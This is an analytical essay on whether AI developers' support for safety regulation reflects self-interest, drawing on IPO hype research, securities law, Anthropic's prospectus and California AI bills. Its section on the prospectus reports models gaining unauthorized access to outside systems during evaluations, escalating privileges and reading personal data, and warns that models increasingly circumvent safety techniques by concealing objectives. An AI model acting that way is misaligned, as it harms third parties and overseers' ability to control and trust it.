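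In 1986 DuPont began supporting international limits on CFCs. The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC consumption. In early March 1988 DuPont's chief executive rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, the company announced that it would phase them out.

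DuPont had commercial reasons to support limits. It was well placed to develop substitutes, but these were more expensive, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. The new scientific evidence may also have changed its executives' minds. The treaty worked, whatever the company's motives. Governments strengthened it several times and eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals it covers. A scientific assessment backed by the United Nations found in 2023 that the ozone layer was on course to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

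### Does a selfish motive make a law bad?

DuPont's example is an argument against rejecting a law because a company would profit from it. Lawmakers can judge a law by what it requires and how well regulators enforce it, without settling whether a company supports it for sincere reasons.

The 2009 tobacco law shows how to do this. The cancer advocacy group ACS CAN welcomed the law in *U.S. Senate Passes Historic Legislation to End Big Tobacco's Unfettered Access* (2009) because it would let the FDA regulate how companies made and marketed tobacco. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks also praised several of its provisions, including graphic warnings and the power to reduce nicotine. But they criticized it for preventing states from setting their own product standards, giving the industry three nonvoting seats on a scientific advisory committee, and requiring regulators to consider whether a rule would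 create demand for contraband.

They also thought that even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and the company was its leader. If so, no one could tell a good tobacco law from a bad one by whether Philip Morris stood to gain. They still found the company's internal plans useful, because the plans showed which provisions deserved close attention.

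Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that, under some conditions, heading off a law with voluntary measures leaves both companies and the public better off than a political fight would, counting the cost of the fight. The measures may still fall short of what would be best for society. The result also depends on the public knowing what it is giving up, which is harder to assume when companies hide the risks of their products.

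A company's motives matter when lawmakers can't evaluate a proposal themselves. If they rely on the company to say which tests are feasible or where to set a threshold, its interests affect how far they can trust the answer. Motives also help predict what the company will do after the law passes. A company that wanted only a better reputation has reason to lobby for weak enforcement, while one that profits from its competitors' compliance may want strict enforcement, at least against them.

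Lawmakers may even need self-interested supporters. In Kennard's model, helping the less prepared company comply can lead to a weaker law, because the better prepared company then has less to gain and lobbies less for it. A government that offers generous subsidies or free permits to win over a law's opponents could lose some of the law's strongest supporters.

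## Do firms hype themselves before selling shares?

A company that sells shares benefits from a high price on the day of the sale, even if the price falls soon afterwards. It therefore has a reason to use hype, which is communication that temporarily pushes the price above what the shares are worth. Researchers have looked for hype by comparing what companies published before a sale with how their shares performed later. These studies show how companies' public statements tend to change when they have shares to sell, though none of them measured support for regulation.

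### Companies that were already listed

Lang and Lundholm's *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000) examined 41 small industrial companies that sold new shares in 1992. All already had shares trading on an exchange, so these were seasoned offerings, not IPOs.

From about six months before the offering, the companies published much more than before. The increase was greatest in the kinds of announcement that managers are freest to make or withhold, and the companies' current and future profits didn't explain it. It also tended to be larger when existing shareholders were selling some of their own shares in the offering and so stood to gain from a high price. Forecasts and other forward-looking statements did not become more common, but securities law discouraged them before an offering.

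Lang and Lundholm then compared companies that had sharply increased their disclosure with companies that had kept it steady. Both groups' share prices rose before the offering. When the steady companies announced the offering, their share prices fell only slightly and moved normally afterwards. The share prices of the companies that had increased their disclosure fell much more at the announcement and continued to do badly.

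Suppose a share worth $20 rises to $26 while the company promotes itself, falls to $24 when the company announces the sale, and drifts back to $20 over the following year. Investors see through some of the hype at the announcement, but those who buy in the offering still pay $4 too much per share. This is why Lang and Lundholm thought the hype may have worked.

Forty-one small companies in a single year provide limited evidence. Jo and Kim (2007), in *Disclosure frequency and earnings management*, studied 1,431 seasoned offerings from 1990 to 1997. They counted about 103,000 company press releases, issued from two years before each offering's announcement to two years after it. Counting let them cover far more companies than Lang and Lundholm, who had analyzed the content of announcements, but it gave informative and empty press releases the same weight.

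Jo and Kim also estimated how much each company had managed its earnings, or used accounting choices to make its profits look better. Companies that published a lot throughout the four years managed their earnings less, and their shares performed better after the offering. Jo and Kim think frequent disclosure helps investors notice manipulated profits. Companies that published much more before the offering and then went quiet again managed their earnings more, and their shares did particularly badly.

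An increase in press releases before the offering did not by itself predict earnings management. The increase was a concern at companies where it didn't last. The average company issued press releases more often as the offering approached, and the frequency was still rising several months after the announcement. A growing company may have more to announce each year.

### What happened when companies could say more

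In 2005 the SEC relaxed its limits on what companies could say before an offering, and critics feared this would encourage hype. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) found that listed companies took advantage of the change, issuing about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases in the 90 days before filing for an offering than companies had before the reform.

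The increase looks sharp only in comparison with earlier offerings, because the old rules had made companies unusually quiet before they sold shares. After the reform, companies published about as much before an offering as they did at other times.

A larger share of the forecasts and press releases before an offering contained good news after the reform. But companies with more good news did not have worse returns over the 18 months after the offering, which suggests that they had not been exaggerating. Investors also seem to have become better informed. Earlier research found that a company's share price typically falls by 2% to 3% when it announces an offering, partly because investors suspect that managers know something they don't. After the reform, the fall was about 0.7 percentage points smaller.

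Shroff and colleagues warn that share returns are noisy and that their sample may have been too small to detect hype. To explain why Lang and Lundholm's results were different, they cite evidence that listed companies hyped their shares before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting, but not after it. If so, a result from 1992 may be a poor guide to what listed companies do today.

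### Attention before an IPO

Many investors may never have heard of a company that is going public. The economist Robert Merton argued in 1987 that investors have to become aware of a company before they will study it, so even publicity that contains little information can raise demand for its shares. *Creating visibility* (Dambra, Schonberger and Wasley, 2024) tested this idea on companies preparing for an IPO.

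An earlier draft of their study, *Voluntary Disclosure and Firm Visibility* (2018), describes 569 American IPOs between 2004 and 2014. The median company issued only two press releases in the year before it filed its prospectus, and about a third issued none. One in six attended an investor conference. Most press releases were less than a page long, and their most common subject was the company's products.

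Companies that issued more press releases attracted more searches for their filings on the SEC's website. The average company in the draft's sample set its final offer price about 6% below the middle of its initial range, but companies with more press releases tended to price higher relative to their range. For an offering of median size, about $85.5 million, a typical difference in the number of press releases was associated with roughly $2.9 million in extra proceeds. The press releases did not make the shares less volatile or cheaper to trade in the first weeks, which suggests that they made more investors aware of the company without telling them much about its value.

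The draft found no sign that companies with more press releases performed worse than similar companies in the year after the IPO. The published version also found that the effect on prices did not reverse, but it was more cautious about the effect's size, describing the direct links between companies' announcements and IPO prices as limited. The announcements seemed to affect prices mainly by leading investors to look up the company and journalists to write about it.

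Research on news coverage supports the same conclusion. *The Long-Run Role of the Media* (Liu, Sherman and Zhang, 2014) examines coverage of American companies before their IPOs, when strict rules meant that articles contained little real news. Companies with more coverage had higher long-term values and more analysts following them. The attention may have brought them investors who stayed, since the effect of hype would normally have worn off.

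Researchers disagree about how publicity affects share prices on the first day of trading. The 2018 draft found that companies with more press releases had larger price jumps. *Media Coverage and IPO Pricing around the World* (Chen, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) found smaller jumps after more media coverage and concluded that the coverage had made investors better informed. A jump can mean that publicity excited investors or that the underwriters set the offer price too low. The 34% jump when Anthropic's shares began trading is therefore weak evidence of hype, and the company received none of the gain.

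### Paying for persuasion

Some companies going public hire outside investor-relations consultants to write press releases and speeches, pitch stories to journalists and prepare managers to meet investors. In *Investor relations and IPO performance*, Chahine, Colak and colleagues (2020) studied 769 American IPOs from 2006 to 2016, some of which used these consultants. Nearly half of the companies that went public in 2016 did.

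Companies with consultants received more optimistic news coverage. Their final offer prices were higher relative to the range they first proposed, and their shares rose more on the first day. Over the next year, however, their shares did worse than those of other newly listed companies. Analysts made more optimistic forecasts about companies with consultants, which then reported disappointing earnings more often. The investors who responded to the good publicity were mainly individuals and small institutions with little experience of IPOs.

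Others may have gained more than the company did. When a share price is likely to jump, underwriters can give shares to favored clients, who may reward them with other business. Chahine and colleagues found that the larger jumps occurred mainly where underwriters or venture capital firms had conflicts of interest like this. So when a company's publicity looks like hype, its managers may not be the only people behind it.

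Companies that hired consultants also tended to be small and risky, with inexperienced chief executives, so they might have disappointed investors anyway. Chahine and colleagues tried to correct for this, but that explanation is hard to rule out completely. Companies that kept their consultants for longer performed better, which again suggests that investors should be most wary of publicity that ends soon after the sale.

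### Environmental and social claims

Claims about a company's environmental and social conduct are the closest parallel in this research to claims about AI safety. Both may appeal to investors who care about more than profit, and both are hard for outsiders to check. *Venture Capital Backing and ESG Disclosure in Private Firms* (2026) examined such claims at more than 36,000 private American companies between 2013 and 2023. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) The researchers counted how often 67 terms on these subjects appeared in archived copies of the companies' homepages.

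About 7,300 of the companies had backing from venture capital firms, which invest in young companies and often help run them. Companies without this backing used about 39% more of the terms in the year before an IPO and were more likely to start using them. Venture-backed companies showed no such increase. They had added the terms gradually as they raised money, and by their later funding rounds they used about 17% more than before their first venture investment.

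Neither group made more of these claims before an acquisition. Someone buying a whole company can usually inspect it privately before paying, so the text on its homepage may matter less.

The 39% increase fits the idea that companies make themselves look responsible when they need public investors. But both groups used more of the terms in the year of the IPO and continued to do so afterwards. If the companies had only wanted to impress buyers, one would expect the claims to disappear after the IPO. The companies may also have been preparing for questions that shareholders would keep asking.

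The researchers didn't examine whether companies that made more claims before an IPO behaved better, or how their shares performed. Across all the private companies, those that used more of the terms were more likely to have a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental standards. The claims therefore seem to have been somewhat informative on average, but those a company added just before an IPO may have been less so.

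### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that examined both disclosure and later returns.

| Study | Offerings | What the researchers measured | Did shares do worse later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and Lundholm | 41 by listed companies, 1992 | Amount and content of disclosure | Yes, after a sharp increase |
| Jo and Kim | 1,431 by listed companies, 1990–97 | Number of press releases | Yes, after a temporary increase |
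| Shroff and colleagues | By listed companies, before and after the 2005 reform | Forecasts and press releases | No clear evidence |
| *Voluntary Disclosure and Firm Visibility* | 569 IPOs, 2004–14 | Press releases and conferences | No |
| Chahine and colleagues | 769 IPOs, 2006–16 | Use of outside consultants | Yes |

Part of the explanation is that a listed company already has a share price and investors who follow it. Extra publicity is less likely to introduce it to new investors, so a price rise that follows may be due more to exaggeration. An unlisted company can gain new investors just by becoming known, and the resulting price rise need not reverse later.

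That can't explain why the two IPO studies disagree, since they covered many of the same years. But they measured different things. One counted short product announcements, which mostly reflect how hard a company is trying to get noticed. The other looked at consultants, who also try to make the coverage more favorable. The benefits of attention seem to last, while the effect of persuasion tends to wear off once investors see the company's results.

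All five studies treat a later fall in the share price as the main sign of hype, because the price should fall as investors learn that a statement misled them, but stay up if the statement was accurate or just drew their attention to the company. This test works reasonably well for claims about profits, which investors can check within a few quarters. Even then it isn't conclusive, because managers may honestly have expected good results.

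Checking whether the share price later falls back works much less well for claims about safety. Suppose a company is not committed to safety, but its reputation for safety attracts customers and raises its profits for years. Investors who paid more because of that reputation would have paid a fair price, so the shares would not fall back. This would show that the company had not misled investors about its value, but not that it was willing to give up profit for safety.

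### How far this applies to AI developers

The companies in these studies were very different from the largest AI developers. Anthropic raised roughly 950 times as much at pricing as the median company in the 2018 draft, and it was famous long before it filed. The draft left out 40 companies that already had extensive press coverage, including Facebook, Google and Tesla, because they had little need to become better known. Adding them made little difference to the results, but they were too few to show how famous companies behave.

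An AI developer's public statements are therefore unlikely to help its share sale the way a press release helps an unknown company. They could still persuade investors who already know the company that its products are powerful or its managers responsible. The evidence from listed companies is relevant in that respect, though most of it comes from small companies with much less press scrutiny.

There are also too few AI offerings to study in the same way. Suppose the returns of newly listed companies typically differ from those of similar companies by 50 percentage points over a year. In a sample of 569, chance would typically shift the average by about 2 points, so researchers could detect a fairly small effect of hype. With two companies, such as SpaceX and Anthropic, chance would shift the average by about 35 points. Investors won't have a full year of Anthropic's returns until November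 2027, and even then a fall could have many causes, including a general decline in AI stocks.

These studies also cannot show whether investors reward or punish support for regulation. If investors punish it, a company that kept calling for strict laws before selling shares would be making those shares less attractive rather than hyping them.

### The steady-record test

The studies suggest a test for hype that needs no share-price data, which is comparing a company's statements shortly before a sale with those it has made for years. A large increase in their number or strength is consistent with hype, while little change is evidence against it.

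To apply the test, an observer could follow Jo and Kim by examining the two years before the offering's announcement and the two years after, excluding statements about the offering itself. A developer that usually calls for regulation once every six months but does so eight times in the six months before its sale would have a suspicious record, unlike one that does so four times in every six-month period, including the last one before its sale.

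The observer should then look for other reasons for the increase. If Congress had just taken up a major AI bill, developers with no plans to sell shares might be making more statements too. Legal limits on communication can also make a company go quiet before an offering, so a pause followed by a return to normal shouldn't count as a surge. The observer should be more suspicious of a sharp increase if existing shareholders are selling in the offering, because Lang and Lundholm found the largest increases in such cases.

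An observer should compare what a developer's statements say as well as how many there are. A developer could publish one essay every six months but switch from cautious proposals to dramatic claims just before its IPO. The work on consultants suggests that such a change in tone may matter more than a change in quantity.

A sharp increase in a company's statements before a share sale is only moderate evidence of hype. Suppose two-thirds of companies that hype themselves, and one-third of those that don't, make many more statements before a sale. An observer who starts 50% confident that a company is hyping itself should become 67% confident after seeing a sharp increase, or 33% confident after seeing a steady record. These proportions are invented, but the real ones are probably not extreme, because companies have many ordinary reasons to say more as they grow. Hype becomes more likely if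 the company goes quiet soon after the sale, and less likely if it keeps making the same demands.

A steady record is harder to interpret for a company that raises money often. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to private investors many times before considering an IPO, so they may never have gone long without selling shares. Venture-backed companies gradually make more environmental and social claims, which could reflect better management or a series of smaller efforts to impress the next investor. The most useful comparison for such a company may be with its statements from its earliest years, or with positions it has held despite investors' objections.

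## Does securities law make safety statements harder to fake?

American securities law can make a false safety claim expensive, but only if someone can show that it was false and that investors would have cared. A specific claim in a prospectus is therefore more credible than the same claim in an essay. But much of what companies tell investors about safety is too vague for anyone to sue over.

### What a company may say before it sells shares

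The Securities Act of 1933 prohibits a company from offering shares to the public before it files a registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares, so an enthusiastic interview before the filing can break the law even if nobody mentions the sale. Investors who buy after an illegal offer have a year to demand their money back.

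A few exemptions let companies keep talking. Rule 135 allows a short notice that an offering is planned. Anthropic (2026) used it on 1 June for a two-paragraph announcement that gave no price, number of shares or description of the business. A rule from the 2005 reform exempts statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, as long as they don't mention the offering. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* 44 days before Anthropic's public filing on 26 October, so it would meet the timing requirement. An essay about public policy might not count as an offer in any case.

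Google ran into these rules in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole interview to its prospectus, which also made the company liable for any false statements in the interview.

### The price of a false prospectus

The offering rules limit even truthful promotion, while Section 11 of the 1933 act lets investors sue over inaccuracy. They can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, and usually don't have to show that they read the document.

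The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to ask for evidence before a safety claim goes into the prospectus. Anthropic's offering had 22 underwriters (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). SEC staff review the filing but don't provide the same check. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

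Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price. Suppose Anthropic's shares, which it sold at $83, are worth $60 when investors sue over a false statement. The loss is $23 a share. If the company can prove that $15 of this came from a general fall in AI stocks, it owes $8 a share. Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares, so damages could reach about $9 billion if every buyer had kept their shares and joined the suit.

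Lying can be profitable despite that deterrent. A false safety claim that raises the offer price by $1 brings in about $1.1 billion. If exposure later lowers the price by only that dollar, the company at worst gives back what it gained. With a 50% chance of exposure, the lie is profitable on average unless exposure would lower the price by more than $2. With a 10% chance, the fall would have to exceed $10. The price could fall that far if investors stopped believing everything else the company had told them. A deliberate liar also risks fines, lost customers and a prison sentence like Elizabeth Holmes's.

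Section 11 is also less useful to investors when an IPO does well. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price of $83. If bad news about safety had then cut the price to $85, anyone who bought at the opening price would have lost money but could have claimed nothing under Section 11, because the shares were still worth more than the offer price.

Investors who buy on the exchange must also trace their shares to the registration statement they say was false, the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This is normally easy in the first months after an IPO, when existing shareholders have agreed not to sell. But according to 梁's (2026) comparison of two versions of the prospectus, *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, Anthropic's terms allowed up to 316 million other shares onto the market on the first day of trading. Someone who bought that day may struggle to prove where their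 shares came from.

A separate rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers essays, speeches and interviews as well as official filings. Investors who sue under it must prove that the speaker misled them deliberately or recklessly, and that this caused their loss. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that the rule covers misleading half-truths but not pure silence. A company that publishes no safety results is therefore usually less exposed to such suits than one that publishes only its good results.

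### Promises and opinions

Many statements about safety concern the future. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that protects listed companies' forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. Congress excluded IPOs, which are perhaps when investors know least about a company. A company going public can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings can defeat a claim that a forecast was misleading.

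Even with the exclusion, a broken promise is not always a false statement. Under Section 11, courts judge a prospectus as of the day it takes effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). If the prospectus accurately described a safety practice that day, it would not become false because the company dropped the practice in December. Investors would have to show that the company already planned to drop the practice, or that the prospectus left out something important about the risk that the practice would end.

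Securities law treats opinions similarly. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker omits facts about its basis that investors would expect to hear. A company that had run no tests could therefore face legal trouble for saying "We believe our tests are adequate". Anthropic wrote in the filing that it believes AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That opinion is about what companies should do and contains almost nothing that anyone could disprove.

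### Where courts draw the line

Courts call a statement puffery when they consider it too vague to mislead investors. "Safety is our priority" is a typical example, because no fact would clearly make it false. By contrast, releasing a single untested model would falsify the claim "We test every model for biological weapons risks before release."

Context can affect whether a general safety claim creates legal risk. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people. Investors sued, alleging that Massey had misled them about safety. The company had said in general terms that safety came first, but it had also published a rate of injuries that kept miners off work and compared it favorably with the industry's. The investors alleged that the true rate was much worse. In 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss the case, and Massey's new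 owner later settled it for $265 million. Massey's slogan might have been harmless alone, but it became riskier because the company kept using its safety record to reassure investors.

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the same month killed 11 people and led to a similar suit against BP. Investors alleged that BP had described a safety management system as covering all its operations, when it didn't apply to rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the claims over some vaguer statements but let claims like this one proceed.

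BP's investors still had difficulty collecting. A court refused to let those who bought before the explosion sue as a class, because some might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, and their method of calculating damages didn't account for that. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2015. Investors who bought after the explosion accused BP of understating how much oil was leaking, which was easier to translate into a loss per share than the quality of a safety program. They were allowed to sue as a class and settled for $175 million.

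In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), by contrast, a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the investors. Regulators had barred Cigna, a health insurer, from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures. Investors argued that Cigna had misled them with earlier statements that it had policies and procedures to comply with the rules, and with a code of ethics that stressed integrity. The court found these too generic to rely on. It also noted that Cigna had described the rules as complex and changing, which suggested caution rather than confidence about its compliance.

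An AI developer's claim to be "committed to responsible development" looks like Cigna's statements, while a claim that outside experts tested a model for a particular danger and got a particular result looks more like Massey's reported injury rate.

Securities cases about AI have more often concerned what a product can do than how safe it is. In April 2025, for example, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when human workers were doing it. That August, Tesla shareholders brought a case closer to safety, alleging that the company hid the risk that its self-driving cars, including its robotaxis, were dangerous. Investors can cite traffic violations as evidence that a car is unsafe, but it is harder to test in court whether a chatbot's developer takes catastrophic risk seriously.

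### Why warnings are cheap

A company may be sued for saying that its safeguards passed every test, whereas warning that they may fail gives it a defense if they do. It is also hard to sue a company for warning about a catastrophe that never happened, so lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of.

This applies whether or not the company is committed to safety, so a dire warning in a prospectus barely changes the odds that it is. The warning might be somewhat costly if it reduces demand for the shares, but investors expect long lists of risks. Anthropic's prospectus was full of warnings about catastrophe and first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, and the shares sold at $83. The warnings didn't ruin the sale, though nobody knows what the price would have been without them.

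A company can still get into legal trouble if it warns that something might happen when it already has. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Investors sued, alleging that Facebook knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The federal appeals court that covers California let part of their case proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but then left it in place. A developer whose models have already broken into computers would therefore take a legal risk by writing only that they "could" do so.

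### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing of 26 October, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing of more than 250. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the section ran to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's 15,600-word section.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared the concern. It also warned that its models were getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

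Leaving these warnings out might have been riskier than including them. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, one of the company's safety researchers, had put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%. Before the filing became public, the website The State of AI argued that if Anthropic played down the danger, Hubinger's words would contradict it. The earlier statements are better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, because no securities lawyer required them.

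Readers disagreed about how frank the warnings were. Mills thought they were the most extreme in the history of IPOs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that existential risk came up only briefly and that the company mostly treated alignment as an ordinary problem. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz was writing for readers who already knew Anthropic.

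The most informative passage about misbehaving models describes events that had already happened. During cybersecurity evaluations, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to the passage, a mistake in setting up the test had left the models connected to the internet, and they had been working for about 10 to 34 hours. One used a password it found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

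梁 presents this as a change between the amendments of 2 and 10 November, when Anthropic moved misbehaving models to the top of its risk factors and stated as fact what it had previously described as possible. But Mills had already described the incidents in October. The 10 November amendment made them more prominent, as one would expect from lawyers who knew about the Facebook case, and may also have followed comments from the SEC.

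### Politics and slowing down

Anthropic also warned that its positions on AI regulation could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It wrote that its advocacy had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, and that it had backed political groups and expected to keep doing so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

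The warning is weak evidence that supporting regulation hurts Anthropic, because it is as easy to make as the others and some of the troubles listed with it have different causes. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to permit all lawful military uses of its models, not because it had endorsed a bill. The warning also makes future advocacy safer for Anthropic, since shareholders who lose money because of that advocacy will find it hard to argue that the company hid the risk.

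The statement that Anthropic expects to continue supporting regulation is more useful, because it would be misleading if managers had already decided to stop. But it doesn't commit them to any particular bill, and they could support weaker laws without contradicting it.

Anthropic was even more careful about the pace of development. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. It also told investors that its business would lose to rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that elsewhere the company warned that safety measures might slow its progress and reduce revenue growth. Anthropic has therefore warned shareholders about the cost of slowing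 down without promising them that it will.

Amodei went further on the first day of trading, saying that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, according to NPR. He made this promise the day after the registration statement took effect, so Section 11 doesn't cover it. Investors could sue for fraud, but they would have to prove that he didn't mean it, and Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough.

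The prospectus contains the version that the company was prepared to put in a document that would make it liable for mistakes. Amodei may still have meant what he said in the speech, because lawyers may soften even promises that a company intends to keep.

### Which sentences would expose Anthropic?

| What Anthropic told investors | What would show that it was false | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
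| Advanced AI could pose existential risks | Practically nothing | Almost none |
| Its legal structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety | Hard to define | Very low |
| It expects to continue its political advocacy | A decision, before the sale, to stop | Low |
| It may imminently reach its own threshold for AI-accelerated research | Internal estimates that pointed the other way | Moderate |
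| It found no evidence that the four models pursued other goals or tried to evade oversight | Investigators' records of such evidence | High |
| It delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect against theft | Records showing no delay, or a different reason for it | High |

The threshold in the fourth row comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on what safeguards it needs as its models improve. Rijo found that the company added this sentence on 2 November. The word "may" leaves room for error, but Anthropic based the statement on internal estimates that a court could ask to see. The statement could also have attracted investors who want fast progress, so it isn't purely a warning.

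The assurance about the four models describes only what Anthropic found, so it could be literally true even if the investigation was superficial. Under *Omnicare*, though, investors might argue that they were entitled to know how thorough the investigation was.

Anthropic's training delay comes closest to the costly signal that Spence's theory requires. Schedules, messages and computing bills would show whether the delay happened, so claiming one is much riskier for a company that didn't wait than for one that did. But even a true claim doesn't establish the motive. Anthropic delayed training so that nobody could steal the model, and a company that cared only about profit would also want to protect a product that costs so much to build.

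## Which laws have AI developers backed, opposed and drafted?

Anthropic has supported more AI safety laws than the other large developers, though several required little that it wasn't already doing. OpenAI, Google and Meta have more often opposed state laws or asked Congress to override them.

Four questions apply to every position. Did the law demand more than the company already did? Would it have burdened the company's rivals more than the company itself? Could the company's support have changed the outcome? Did its private lobbying match its public words? The last question is the hardest to answer because outsiders usually learn about private lobbying only from a leak or a records request.

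### The 2023 calls for licensing

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. Amodei told the same subcommittee in July that powerful new models needed testing and auditing. Google preferred to divide regulation among existing agencies. Meta was giving away its models for anyone to modify, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused other companies of using safety as a pretext for regulatory capture.

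Licensing would have required more than any developer was already doing. It would also have been harder on startups than on OpenAI, and perhaps hardest on Meta, which couldn't recall a model once thousands of people had downloaded it. But Congress wasn't close to passing a licensing law, so OpenAI risked almost nothing when Altman supported one. By May 2025 he was telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. His views may have changed as Chinese competition grew, but his 2023 testimony was a poor guide to what OpenAI would accept two years later.

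### California's SB 1047

In 2024 AI companies debated a specific bill in California's legislature, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state attorney general could have sued those that didn't. A California State Assembly committee also wanted outside audits starting in 2028.

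That July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to penalize companies mainly after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent, and to drop plans for a new regulatory division. Legislators accepted many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, although he wasn't certain. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists his remaining objections, including the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. He thought the burdens were "likely to be manageable" if officials used their powers with restraint.

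OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Musk, who had founded xAI the year before, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, he wrote in his veto message that most of the world's leading AI companies are in California, and the state's laws have often influenced national policy. The bill would therefore have been close to a national rule in effect.

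Amodei gave his own account of these events in a post on X in early December 2026, replying to a critic of Anthropic's record. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translates the whole post into Chinese. He wrote that Anthropic expected a veto unless a large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, and that Anthropic was then too small to count. He spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks, wrote alternative versions of its structure, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided even the amended bill was too strict. He also said an investor had made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

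If this is right, one of the larger companies might have saved the bill by staying neutral, but Anthropic could not have saved it alone. Since Anthropic expected a veto, the August letter is only modest evidence of a safety commitment. Its effort to win over other companies is better evidence, because a company that wanted only the credit for backing SB 1047 would have had no reason to spend weeks trying to make it acceptable to its competitors. ExxonMobil, by comparison, liked talking about a carbon tax but did little to get one passed. But most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's effort comes from Amodei.

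Some safety advocates complained that Anthropic had weakened a strong bill, which failed anyway. Amodei thinks the original version never had a chance. He also thinks advocates who pushed for it helped create the coalition against regulation that Anthropic spent the next two years fighting.

### Transparency laws and the proposed moratorium

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is much milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic was the first large developer to endorse it, three weeks before the signing.

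Anthropic has said that the law formalizes practices that responsible developers already followed voluntarily, so supporting it required little sacrifice. It added that the law would stop companies from quietly dropping these practices as competition intensified. A company that wanted the freedom to drop them would lose more from this than one that expected to keep them. The endorsement is therefore slightly better evidence that Anthropic intended to keep them than its compliance costs alone would suggest.

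Anthropic also had few stricter laws it could have backed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the toughest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53, but that the bill's author had to compromise until another large developer was at least neutral. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had joined the European Union's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it a positive step.

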